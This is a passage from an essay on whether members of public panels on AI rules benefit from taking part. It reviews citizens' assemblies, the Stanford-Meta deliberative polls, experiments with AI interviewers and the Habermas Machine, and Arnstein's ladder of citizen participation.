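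During the first weekend, members looked at a list of AI tools the county already used, including licence-plate cameras and software that suggests questions to emergency call operators. One member asked why they were there if the county had already gone ahead. Another, Hillary Moralez, told KNKX that the county had made many decisions where "I don't think that we had any input". In a study by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, students rated a procedure as less fair when they could speak only after the decision, and these members seem to have reacted similarly.

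Moralez had hoped to "just stop everything" but accepted by the end that this wasn't an option. She still praised the "really respectful dialog" with members who liked AI, and she had come to see that AI could be useful for translation. Because she didn't get the full outcome she wanted, her praise is some evidence that the process itself benefited her. She did get part of it, though, since the assembly recommended that humans always make final decisions and that staff disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails.

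Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, was less content. She had joined because of AI's effect on the environment, and complained that the facilitators were "very dismissive about our environmental concerns". The director of Civic Genius replied that they had to protect everyone's time and focus on what the county directly controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote a list of environmental recommendations outside the sessions, and after some argument the facilitators agreed to add it to the final report as an appendix. Rhodes evidently still cared about the work despite feeling dismissed, and a single rating on a feedback form would not have shown both her complaint and her extra effort.

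Several members also asked why they couldn't hear from county employees, whose work the assembly's rules would govern. The county executive had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. That aim was reasonable, but keeping them away had a drawback for members, because people are more likely to feel heard when a decision-maker is in the room. One of the council members who sponsored the assembly did come to watch the final vote. He told KNKX that some of the ideas would probably be "crazy and unimplementable" and others would be awesome.

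A recommendation needed 80% support to pass. A proposal that the county use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments got 79%. If all 29 members voted, one more vote would have passed it. Unlike the statements that narrowly failed in Anthropic's exercise, it still appeared in the final report, which included several dozen proposals with between 50% and 80% support. The members who supported these proposals could see that the county would at least read about them.

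After several hours of voting, everyone was ready to go home, according to KNKX. Members exchanged phone numbers and took a group photograph. Some were optimistic about the county's response, while others still doubted it would take their recommendations seriously. Theo Moriarty, a teacher, thought that assemblies like this could help form "a baseline of trust" in government and corporations. According to Mehr Demokratie, the council had agreed beforehand to respond to the proposals. It recognised the assembly's work in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*), but this commits it to very little and so does not resolve the members' doubts about what it would do next.

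### Shorter accounts from other panels

Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, organised its panel during the country's presidency of the Council of the European Union. The ministry drew 60 residents by lot, and they worked from February to April 2024. The ministry's *Citizen's panel on AI issues* says that they had to overcome their apprehension about such a complex subject. The members' report, published by the public consultation organisation Missions Publiques (2024), opens with a poem in which one member compares AI to TNT and the splitting of the atom.

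On the last day, every member of the Belgian panel commented on the draft report, and the organisers either worked the comments into the text or printed them at the end. This gave members control over what the report said, though not over what governments did with it. OpenAI's collective alignment study had no such review, so its participants couldn't say whether the company had understood them.

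One member called the experience "highly educational and inspiring", according to *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit*, an article on a German website about citizens' assemblies. The same member was heartened that people had thought about under-represented groups as well as themselves, and hoped the panel's work would lead to concrete action. The ministry had promised that the panel's vision would inform Belgian and European policy. But the European Parliament approved the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in March 2024, before the panel finished, so the panel could at most influence later laws or how governments applied the Act. *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, published by the Belgian EU Presidency, reports that the panel concluded some distance remained between citizens' concerns and the Act's content.

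Taiwan's assembly was much shorter. On 23 March 2024, 447 people met online in small groups to discuss how AI could help deal with deepfakes and false information, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, says the government had texted 200,000 random phone numbers. Each group had about ten people, and an idea advanced only if the person who proposed it could convince the others.

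Participedia, an online collection of case studies, reports that members viewed the assembly positively and answered more factual questions correctly afterwards. They also found the topics more complex than they had expected. That may be a sign of learning, but it doesn't show that they felt more capable, and some may have felt less so. Participedia also reports that 436 of the 447 people who attended stayed for the whole event and completed both surveys. Very few can have disliked it enough to leave, although it lasted only an afternoon, and staying that long is easier than attending for three weekends.

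Twelve of the 44 groups consisted of people who work in digital fields, a much larger share than in Taiwan as a whole, although Tang describes the participants as statistically the same as the wider population. People in digital fields probably found the discussion easier to follow than most of the public would have, so the positive views may not be typical.

In Britain, Connected by Data, which campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data, organised the People's Panel on AI in 2023. Hopkins Van Mil, a public dialogue company, ran the sessions and reported the panel's conclusions. Reflecting on the panel, Connected by Data (2024) saw power in having people listen and talk to each other around a summit. It added that such a panel may make the public "voices and perspectives" for policymakers to hear, rather than decision-makers. Members who are told this beforehand will know what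 they are joining.

In a joint message at the end of a 2025 citizens' assembly on AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, the 40 participants "welcome the process" and proudly present their 20 proposals, according to EPFL. Their pride may well be genuine, but a joint statement includes only what all its signatories will endorse, so it is poor evidence of whether any of them were bored or disappointed.

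### Ratings and opinions in the Stanford polls

The largest panels on AI are the deliberative polls that Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run with Meta. In one of these polls, in October 2023, people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a weekend of online video calls that alternated between small groups and question sessions with experts. Software managed the queue of speakers and prompted quiet people to talk. An advisory committee checked the briefing materials, which gave arguments for and against each proposal.

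Participants in all four countries rated the event at least 8 out of 10. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that helped run it, reports that participants valued both the discussions and the experts. A Brazilian participant said, "I'd never stopped much before to think about the topic." This is another example of Mill's educational benefit, which doesn't depend on whether Meta changed anything.

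The polls also measured participants' opinions of AI. The share of Americans who said AI had a positive impact on their lives rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. This rise doesn't show whether they enjoyed taking part, because people can enjoy a weekend of learning about AI and still worry about it. Moralez, for example, praised her assembly and remained deeply concerned about AI. A company that sells AI also has a commercial interest in people's opinion of it, so a developer would be wrong to present a more favourable opinion as a benefit to participants.

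Opinions may have improved because some participants tried a chatbot and liked it, rather than because of the discussion. The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the two surveys, and some of them apparently tried one because of the event.

Later polls found the same pattern. In October 2024, Meta and Stanford held another forum, on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for users (Stanford CDDRL, *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*). In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed AI glasses and other wearable devices. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that positive views of AI rose in all five countries in 2024, by 1.1 to 11.8 percentage points, and in the United States in 2025, from 38.2% to 47.2%. The report's table attributes the 2025 figures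 to the Meta forum, but its text attributes the 47.2% to an "Industry-Wide Forum", the poll that Stanford began with several companies that year, so it is unclear which forum's participants had changed their minds.

American participants began the 2025 poll with a lower opinion of AI than those in 2023. A weekend of deliberation raised opinions by a few points, but the 2025 participants still finished less positive than the 2023 participants had started. Other experience in the two years between the polls seems to account for the drop.

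There is also some evidence of learning. In 2023, the share who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States, but by only 2.9 in Brazil and 3.9 in Germany. Participants in the 2025 poll became much more willing to give an opinion. When asked whether AI glasses should always be processing their surroundings and decide for themselves what to record, 13.3% had no answer before the discussion and 3.9% had none afterwards. This may reflect a greater sense of competence, but people who have just discussed a question for hours may also be embarrassed to answer "don't know".

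### Whether taking part makes people want a say

A panel might also persuade its members that people like them should have a say. The Behavioural Insights Team reports that towards the end of the 2023 forum, participants urged technology companies to keep holding such events. This is encouraging, but these participants had volunteered for the weekend and may already have believed the public should be consulted.

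The 2025 poll asked a related question about who should decide how people use AI glasses in public. Support for letting people decide for themselves rose from 59.2% to 67.9% after the discussion. Most of this change seems to have come from people forming a view for the first time, rather than from participants coming to want more control. The share with no opinion fell by 9 points, about as much as support rose, and the average score rose only from 6.76 to 7.06, which is within the range of chance.

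Support for having no rules at all fell from 35.8% to 24.3%, but after the discussion only 38.9% wanted governments to decide and 23.9% wanted companies to. The five options did not include a panel of ordinary users, and deciding for oneself when to wear glasses is different from having a say in rules for everyone. The answers are therefore as consistent with a wish to be left alone as with a wish for public participation.

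### Panels on values and panels on policy

Of these panels, the 2023 Stanford–Meta forum came closest to setting AI values. Its participants considered whether a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot, discuss topics that some people find offensive, or be available for romantic relationships. A developer could copy the answers almost directly into a model specification. The 2024 forum on agents was similar, while the 2025 forum covered both how glasses should behave and who should make the rules. The Belgian, Taiwanese and Snohomish panels dealt with public policy, including which systems a government should use and how it should regulate companies. The People's Panel was also meant to inform policymaking.

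Members of both kinds of panel gave similar praise. The fairest comparison is between Taiwan's assembly and the Stanford–Meta polls, which used the same method and online platform, and the assembly's members were also positive. The comparison is still rough, because the events differed in country, length and commissioner. It gives no reason to think that people enjoy discussing how a chatbot should behave more or less than they enjoy discussing the law.

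Participants in different panels may differ more in how disappointed they are afterward than in how much they enjoyed taking part. Snohomish residents can ask their council what became of the 35 recommendations and vote against its members if they dislike the answer, while participants in Meta's forum have no comparable remedy. A Meta employee told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment was "very real", but that it was still working out how best to use such input. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, wrote for Meta that the company had published the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could benefit from them too.

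However, a company can change how its chatbot behaves without a new law. If Meta told participants that it had adopted one of their principles, they might see a result much sooner than the Belgian panel did. A values panel could therefore be more satisfying or more frustrating than a policy panel, depending on whether the developer is willing to act.

Members of a values panel may also feel more restricted in what they can discuss. Rhodes could argue that data centres were relevant to a county's use of AI, and she eventually got her appendix. A panel deciding how a chatbot should answer questions has even less room for someone who objects to building the chatbot. One participant in OpenAI's 2023 assembly made such an objection, in a statement the moderators could not act on.

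### How far to trust the praise

People who accept an invitation to spend a weekend discussing AI are unusual. Chang and colleagues deal with this problem best, because they report how many people dropped out at each stage. The polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its online panels, and about a third (5,476) were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these, and 1,545 (39%) came. If they had invited everyone who was interested and the same share had come, about 13% of the people interviewed would have taken part. Chang and colleagues weighted the results to match each country's population on characteristics such as age, gender and education, but weighting can't correct for participants being keener on discussion than other people.

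How much this matters depends on the claim. Suppose the 13% who would come give the event 8 out of 10, and everyone else would have given it 5. The average for the whole population would be 5.4, so it would be wrong to say that the public enjoys such events. But if a developer holds a voluntary panel, the panel only needs to benefit the people who attend, and the developer has their ratings.

Most of those ratings are near the top of the scale, so it's hard to tell a good panel from an excellent one. An average can also hide a few members' terrible experiences. If 85% of members rate a panel 10 and 15% rate it 0, the average is 8.5, the same as if half rated it 8 and half 9. Of these accounts, KNKX's interviews best address these problems because they record what particular members liked and disliked at several points during the assembly. But they cover only six or seven named people, too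 few to show how common each reaction was.

Reports that members were happy often come from the panels' organisers and commissioners. The Belgian ministry described its own panel as "Citizen participation of the highest order!", and Connected by Data wrote the reflection on the panel it had organised. Members may also be reluctant to criticise hosts who have looked after them for three weekends. The evidence from Snohomish County is the most independent because outside reporters covered its assembly. However, KNKX and its partner Cascade PBS had published the articles that prompted the assembly, and their reporter spoke to members about those articles. FIDE North America, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, will also formally evaluate the assembly, but according to National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, it was also to advise on the design.

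Few panels have a control group. The 2023 Stanford–Meta forum has the best design, with a control group of 1,108 people who had also said they were interested but did not attend. They are a much better comparison than the general public. However, 74% of the control group completed the final survey, while only 39% of those invited to the forum attended, so the participants were probably keener than the controls. The researchers could have reduced this problem by also surveying the invited people who did not attend and counting them with the participants.

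A control group of this kind can show whether the event changed opinions or knowledge, but its members can't rate an event they didn't attend. Researchers could separate the value of having a say from the value of learning and spending time with other people by offering a second group the same weekend program as a course on AI, as in the comparison suggested earlier for the moral graph interviews.

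Most of these panels recorded members' opinions at or soon after the final session, when members were tired, proud and on good terms with each other, and could not yet know what would happen to their work. The People's Panel comes closest to a longer follow-up. Researchers consulted it again for a later review of evidence about public attitudes to AI, and University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people’s experiences and opinions* says they are sharing the findings as an online comic because of the panel's advice. Members who stayed involved could see something they had changed. But they are also likely to be the ones who enjoyed the panel most, and it is easier to change how research findings are presented than to change a government's policy on AI.

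## Studies of AI tools for taking part in collective decisions

Some members of the Snohomish County panel enjoyed the discussion but doubted that the county would act on it, so people can feel heard without trusting the process. Researchers who build AI tools for group decisions have begun to measure feeling heard and trust separately. They can also give a tool to some people and not to others, which panel organisers rarely do. Their studies concern matters such as wages, immigration and food donations, so applying the results to rules for AI involves some guesswork.

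### An experiment in which everyone lost

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) studied losers' consent among 181 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Participants voted on three proposals: raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and strongly favouring domestic over foreign job applicants. Every participant then saw a results page on which the decision had gone against their vote.

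About a week earlier, ninety of the participants had talked to an AI interviewer for about 45 minutes. It asked questions aloud, with follow-ups, about their lives, their work, and their beliefs and experiences related to the three topics.

Eighty-six participants, about half of whom had given interviews, saw a chart between voting and learning the result. It showed interviewed people as small figures. A language model had used each interview to predict how strongly the person would support the proposal, and these predictions set the figures' positions from left to right. The model predicted the correct side 82% of the time. Participants had to open three profiles, one each from people with low, medium and high predicted support. In each profile, they could read a short life story and hear the person describe relevant experiences in a recording from the interview. On average, they listened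 to about six minutes of audio.

Everyone then answered survey questions, which the researchers combined into 18 scores, such as trust in the process. For each score they estimated

score = a + b₁(interview) + b₂(display) + b₃(interview and display) + adjustments for personal characteristics

Here b₁ is the effect of the interview alone, b₂ is the effect of the display alone, and b₃ is whatever the combination adds or takes away. The effects are in standard deviations. An effect of 0.5 would lift an average participant to about the 69th percentile of people who had neither tool. Adding up the coefficients gives each group's position relative to those people:

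| Group | People | Felt heard | Trusted the process | Willing to abide by decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tool | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interview only | 48 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Display only | 44 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Both | 42 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.22 |

The interview raised the sense of being heard by 0.51, with a 90% interval from 0.25 to 0.76. It had no significant effect on 15 of the 18 scores, including trust and willingness to abide by decisions. Interviewed people also reported learning more about the topics, although the interviewer was meant to ask questions, not inform them. Fulay and colleagues think this may be because the interviewed people reflected on their own beliefs.

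The display raised trust by 0.71 (0.41 to 1.01) and understanding of how the decisions came about by 0.77. Its effect on willingness to abide by decisions, the score closest to losers' consent, was about half as large and less certain (p = 0.06).

### Feeling heard and trusting the process

It makes sense that the two tools had different effects. Participants who talked to an attentive interviewer for 45 minutes had plenty of chance to explain their views, but learned nothing about how anyone reached the decision. Those who saw only the display could see other people's positions and hear some of their reasons, though they contributed little more than a vote themselves.

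The difference is clearer in the answers to individual questions. The interview raised agreement with "I felt heard during this process" by about two points, apparently on a seven-point scale, while the display had no detectable effect. The display raised agreement with "I felt that my input was valuable in this process" by about one point, while the interview's effect was smaller and not significant after correction for multiple tests. Neither tool clearly changed whether people thought the proposals reflected their opinions and experiences.

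The researchers combined these three questions into the single "felt heard" score, but people's answers to them were not very consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha was 0.55, and researchers usually want at least 0.7). The 0.51 is therefore an average of a very large effect on feeling heard and much weaker effects on the other two questions. A developer that added an AI interviewer to its public consultation could expect participants to feel heard, but not necessarily to think their input had counted.

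### Why the display did less for interviewed people

The display raised trust by 0.71 among people who had not given an interview, but by only 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53) among people who had. The published intervals imply a 90% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.5 for the 0.18 estimate, so the display may not have raised interviewed people's trust at all. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewed people felt more invested in the process and so reacted more negatively to losing. This would resemble Folger's frustration effect, in which having a voice and still losing leaves people less satisfied.

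The results only partly fit this suggestion. Among people who saw the display, those who had also given an interview felt more heard (0.60 against 0.29) but trusted the process less (0.37 against 0.71). But interviewed people who didn't see the display also lost every vote, and they trusted the process slightly more than people who had neither tool, though the difference could be chance. If investment alone made losing harder, their trust should have fallen too, so something about combining the interview with the display must have mattered. For example, seeing a crowd that mostly disagreed with them may have made the loss more vivid to people who had explained themselves at length.

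The researchers also interviewed 22 participants afterwards, and their answers suggest another explanation. Some who had used both tools were troubled by not knowing whether anyone had looked at their profile. One wanted a guarantee that each profile would reach a minimum number of voters. People who saw only the display had no profile. One of them was pleased that everyone's vote counted equally, but another felt at a disadvantage to participants who could speak, because speaking "gave meat to their vote". The interview tool may have led people to wonder whether other participants had listened to them, and the display didn't show this.

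Answers to the question about valuable input are consistent with this. The display raised agreement by 0.98 points among people who had not given an interview, but lowered it by 0.15 points among people who had. The difference between these effects is only suggestive after correction for multiple tests.

Among the interviewees who saw no display, one said she really did feel heard, another suspected that someone had rigged the process, and a third admitted he would believe the organisers had listened only if he won. People with neither tool had the least reason to feel heard, and one dismissed the whole process as "some bull". These follow-up interviews can suggest possible explanations but cannot show how common any reaction was, because the researchers spoke to at most eight people from each group, all volunteers.

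Researchers could test the two explanations by letting some participants win. If the interview reduces trust because people become invested in the result, it should do so only among losers. If people mainly want to know whether anyone listened, telling them how many others opened their profile should increase their trust even when they lose. Fulay and colleagues consider showing these numbers but worry that people would then perform for an audience, as they do on social media.

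### Trust in a result the researchers had fixed

The researchers chose which profiles each participant saw so that the display agreed with the announced result. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw a crowd with an average predicted support of 41 out of 100, while opponents saw one with an average of 63. The people in the profiles were real, but the sample was biased and the decision was simulated.

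Making the results independent of the votes was a reasonable way to ensure that everyone lost. But the display still raised agreement with "I trust the legitimacy of the votes that came of this process" by about 1.5 points, so perceived legitimacy rose even though the process had no normative legitimacy. One participant recalled suspecting that the vote percentages were not real, but hearing their own recording convinced them that the profiles were genuine. A developer could use such a display to explain an honest decision about its chatbot or to make people accept a decision it had already taken, and participants' ratings would not reveal which it had done.

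The interview results are also weaker because the interviewed participants had returned after a week, while the researchers recruited new people for the rest of the vote. Everyone met the same entry requirements, but people who return for a second session may be more cooperative or more easily pleased. The comparison between people who saw the display and people who didn't is more reliable, because each of those groups included both returning and new participants.

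The study estimated three coefficients for each of 18 scores, which gave it 54 chances to find an effect. Even if neither tool did anything, about five effects would appear by chance at the 10% threshold that matches the study's 90% intervals. The display's effect on trust is too strong to dismiss as chance (p < 0.001). The −0.53 for the combination is much less certain (p = 0.04), and its 95% interval would run from about −1.03 to −0.03. That result deserves another study before a developer decides to stop interviewing people.

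The participants were paid online workers who knew that no law would change, so losing had little effect on them. Many probably already had opinions about wages and hiring, but people are less likely to have opinions about rules for chatbots. Because nobody won, the experiment can't show how much the tools mattered compared with getting the preferred outcome. None of the 18 scores measured enjoyment or satisfaction with life, so even the large effect on feeling heard is only indirect evidence of procedural utility.

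### The Habermas Machine and the statements people preferred

In the best-known earlier experiment, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) used AI to help groups find agreement. They tested their system, the Habermas Machine, with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

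A group, usually of five, considered a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a short opinion. One language model then drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system counted these predicted rankings as votes and returned the top drafts. Members ranked these drafts, criticised the winner, and then ranked a new set that addressed the criticisms. The procedure took about 15 minutes per question.

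Participants rated how strongly they agreed with each statement and how good its argument was, and reported whether their own views had changed. In one part of the study, the researchers trained some participants to write group statements and offered them a bonus for each one that beat the machine's. Group members preferred the machine's statement to the trained participant's 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after people used the machine, but did not rise when people only read and rated each other's opinions.

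None of these measures shows whether people felt heard. In the notation used earlier, a group statement belongs to x, the outcome, while feeling heard depends on p, the process. Suppose one member of a group opposes lowering the voting age and the other four support it. She may prefer the machine's statement because it is clear and includes a sentence on her objection, yet still feel that nobody listened, because no person answered her. Or a human mediator may understand her perfectly but write a clumsy paragraph that she ranks last. People outside the groups who compared the statements found the machine's clearer and more informative, but found no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions.

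One of the experiments came close to testing whether people notice when nobody uses their input. The 245 participants wrote criticisms and then ranked new statements, some from a version of the machine that had received the criticisms and some from one that had not. They preferred the statements that used the criticisms, which is good evidence that their influence improved the result. If the researchers had shown each group only one kind of statement and asked whether members felt heard, they would also have learned something about the value of influence to participants.

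Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a statement because they think it came from a fair process, even if it doesn't fully match their own view. The ratings don't measure how much of the endorsement, if any, reflects satisfaction with the process. They also acknowledge that private exchanges with a machine may lack some advantages of meeting in person, such as the chance to form relationships.

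### Fairness, consensus and delegation in later work

In the essay *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), many of the same researchers ask how people could know that an AI mediator is treating them fairly. They concede that language models are opaque and unpredictable, which can undermine the legitimacy of their output. They propose building principles of fairness into the system and monitoring whether it follows them. For example, designers can choose a way of counting the predicted votes that gives minorities more weight, and outsiders can inspect this choice. This would make the process fairer, but it could increase participants' trust only if they knew about it and understood it.

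Other writers doubt that agreement is the right target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by Volpe (2025) that Habermas himself did not want people to structure deliberation around consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's communicative autonomy. The same paper cites Palomo Hernández (2025), who argues that a system's training data, its target and its method of combining opinions all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. These criticisms of the aim are not evidence that participants feel unheard, but they suggest how that could happen. The system may turn a member's firm objection into a mild reservation that everyone can accept. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistical findings of the 2024 study but argues that AI should support the human and relational parts of deliberation.

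*Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator saves work for the organisers, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This could allow far more people's opinions to count, but it would also remove much of the activity that might benefit them. Having a company simulate participants would have the same drawback, and would leave them with less influence than if they instructed their own representatives.

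### Building the rules of a food charity's algorithm

In an earlier project, people helped build an algorithm that would affect their own work. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that need it. Its staff matched donations to recipients by hand, often choosing whatever was convenient, and 20% of recipients received 70% of the donations. An algorithm could send more food to needier places, but volunteers might then have to drive further.

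The project began with 23 people, including staff, donors, volunteers and employees of recipient organisations, who each built a model of their own judgement. They chose repeatedly between two possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance, poverty rate and time since the last donation, and a program inferred how much weight each person gave to each factor. Participants could also set the weights themselves, and then keep whichever of the two models represented them better.

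For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings using the Borda rule. With three recipients, a model gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its third. If one model ranks them A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A, then A has two points, B has three and C has one, so the system recommends B. The system also shows the average ranking from each group, such as donors or volunteers, to the staff member who makes the final decision.

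Participants in this scheme would have much more lasting influence than someone who votes once on a chatbot's rules. Each person's model would help rank the recipients of every donation, and the charity handles more than 100 donations on a busy day. Everyone could also see how each group had ranked each option. Lee and colleagues suggest that telling people what effect they had can reward their effort, and note that organisers of public participation rarely do this.

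In interviews, participants were confident that their models represented their beliefs. They trusted the combined algorithm, considered it fair, and became more sympathetic to the charity and its difficulties. When the researchers tested the algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the staff had, without losing efficiency.

These results are encouraging for the design of participatory systems, but they do not show that taking part was itself a benefit. The algorithm improved the distribution of food, so participants may have considered it fair for that reason rather than because they had helped to build it. The researchers had no comparison group that received the same algorithm without a say in its design. Only 15 people completed all the individual sessions, and after a year of conversations they may have been reluctant to disappoint the researchers. The people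 who ate the food did not take part, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them.

Later projects applied the idea of building rules with the people affected to other areas. *Power to the People?* mentions work by Lee and others on participatory tools to improve workers' well-being, and *EARN Fairness* (2024) is about how stakeholders can negotiate which measure of fairness an AI system should meet. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) examined published projects and interviewed 12 AI researchers and practitioners. These methods are good for learning how people run such projects, but less useful for learning what participants get from them.

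Fulay and colleagues added comparison groups, gave every participant an unfavourable result, and asked separately about feeling heard and trusting the process. But their participants had no real influence and little at stake. The people who built the food charity's algorithm had both influence and a stake, but that study had no comparison group. A charity could combine the strengths of the two studies by including the models of a randomly chosen half of its volunteers, telling all the volunteers which half they were in, and surveying them after some deliveries had gone against their wishes.

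## What happens when participants have little influence

Most exercises on AI rules leave the final decision with the organisation that commissioned them. People can still enjoy taking part, as many panel members did, but some of their goodwill may depend on believing they will change something. The long history of public consultation outside AI gives some idea of what happens when that belief proves false.

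### Arnstein's ladder

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein ranked American anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes by how much power residents had over the result.

| Rung | What residents can do | Arnstein's category |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Run the programme | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | Hold most of the seats, or a veto, on a particular plan | Citizen power |
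| 6. Partnership | Negotiate and share decisions with officials | Citizen power |
| 5. Placation | Advise, while officials keep the right to decide | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | Give opinions that officials may ignore | Tokenism |
| 3. Informing | Hear what officials plan to do | Tokenism |
| 2. Therapy | Attend sessions meant to correct their own attitudes | Nonparticipation |
| 1. Manipulation | Sit on a rubber-stamp committee | Nonparticipation |

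Tokenism covers the rungs of Arnstein's ladder where people may speak and officials may listen, but nobody is assured that their input will count. Tokenism can still lead to better decisions. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. Residents explained that the same shops gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, so the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Arnstein objects to consultation because residents can't count on officials to respond this way.

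The second rung of Arnstein's ladder of participation, "therapy", poses a problem for anyone who wants to design exercises around the participants. In her example, a father whose baby had died after a hospital doctor sent them home complained to his local anti-poverty agency. Instead of investigating the hospital, the agency invited him to childcare sessions for parents. Arnstein calls this dishonest and arrogant because it treats people's lack of power as a defect in them. Far less is at stake on a chatbot panel, but a developer makes a similar substitution if it gives members confidence and a feeling of being heard instead of the change they asked for.

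The ladder measures power rather than experience, and the experiences Arnstein reports are mostly of anger. Residents of some poor neighbourhoods answered so many surveys that they began to demand a fee. One woman complained that the only result of the questions was that "my washing doesn't get done that day". These people had a lot to lose and had heard many promises, so they had much more reason to be angry than someone who spends seven minutes voting on chatbot rules.

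### Three exercises on the ladder

OpenAI's 2025 survey belongs on the fourth rung of the ladder, consultation, because staff decided what to change without checking their proposals with participants. It stays on that rung even though some changes reached the Model Spec, because participants had no assurance beforehand that any would.

The Snohomish County assembly fits the fifth rung of Arnstein's ladder, placation. Its members wrote their own recommendations and the council had agreed to respond, but the council kept the right to judge which recommendations were feasible. The name "placation" is slightly unfair here, because Arnstein's typical case was a few hand-picked poor residents on a board where others could outvote them, whereas the Snohomish members were chosen by lottery and held every seat in the assembly.

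The village votes that Olken studied in Indonesia reach the seventh rung of Arnstein's ladder, delegated power, because they decided which project the village would propose. They fall short of citizen control because small meetings chose the projects on the ballot and the national programme decided what to fund. Arnstein's American examples of delegated power had a similar limit, because city councils kept a final veto.

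Of these three, only the village votes had a comparison group, and villagers were more satisfied where they could vote. That is some evidence that people are happier when they have more influence, but nobody has made the same comparison for AI rules.

### Approval for decisions already made

In an example Arnstein calls almost typical, a neighbourhood council signs a proposal for a $2 million-a-year centre that would put doctors, welfare workers and employment specialists in one building. Its members proudly tell their neighbours that they took part. After the centre opens, they discover that it only refers people to the same queues at the same agencies, which now turn away anyone without a slip from the centre. Like the imaginary panel whose input the developer discards, the members feel real pride, but they lose it when they learn what they signed.

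Critics expect AI companies to use the public in much the same way. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing". *Power to the People?*, by Birhane and colleagues, raises the same concern that a company can gain legitimacy from participants while it keeps control. Participants also have reason to object, because the company is using their presence. For example, a Snohomish member who wanted to "just stop everything" may find that the county counts her among the residents who helped write its AI policy.

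People who work in the industry describe something less calculated. For *Going Public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners and experts about public participation in commercial AI labs. The interviewees favoured it because they thought it would help to make AI good for society. They also named several obstacles:

- It takes a lot of money and staff time.
- The work is scattered among separate teams.
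- Staff worry about exploiting the people they consult.
- Companies have no incentive to be open about what they do.
- It is hard to know whom to ask about a system that has no single use.

Groves and colleagues found that the result was piecemeal activity that gave participants no power to decide. Their twelve interviews are too few to show how common each obstacle is, and they took place before most of the exercises described earlier. But the lack of any incentive to be open may help explain why participants so rarely hear what happened to their input.

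Some advocates of participation appeal directly to companies' self-interest. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) lists questions to help an organisation decide how much power to share. Its reasons for sharing more include the chance of less criticism and the risk of a backlash from regulators. Rose predicts that public input will "ease anxiety, and boost adoption". These motives are not dishonest, and they could lead a company to give up real power. But a company that mainly wants less criticism has no reason to go further once it has achieved that, and an attractive consultation may achieve it more easily than a binding vote.

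### Whether advisory exercises lead to binding ones

Ovadya and colleagues grant that early exercises such as Anthropic's vote and Meta's forums were imperfect, but defend them as practice that builds the knowledge and capacity organisations will need for more ambitious processes. If a company binds itself to a process that is unrepresentative or easy to manipulate, it may be stuck with a bad decision, and the backlash could discredit the whole idea of public participation.

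Anthropic's vote supports this argument. The company chose a cut-off to match the length of its own constitution, which would be hard to defend if 1,002 people were making binding rules for millions of users. The exercise also had a lasting effect. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later used one clause from the public's constitution to train a model it released.

If advisory exercises prepare the way for binding ones, participants' influence should have grown over the years, but there is little sign that it has. Meta consulted nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about bullying in virtual reality in 2022, then held forums on AI in 2023 and 2024, and remained free to disregard the results. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who advised OpenAI's 2023 grant programme, writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) that the programme never amounted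 to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

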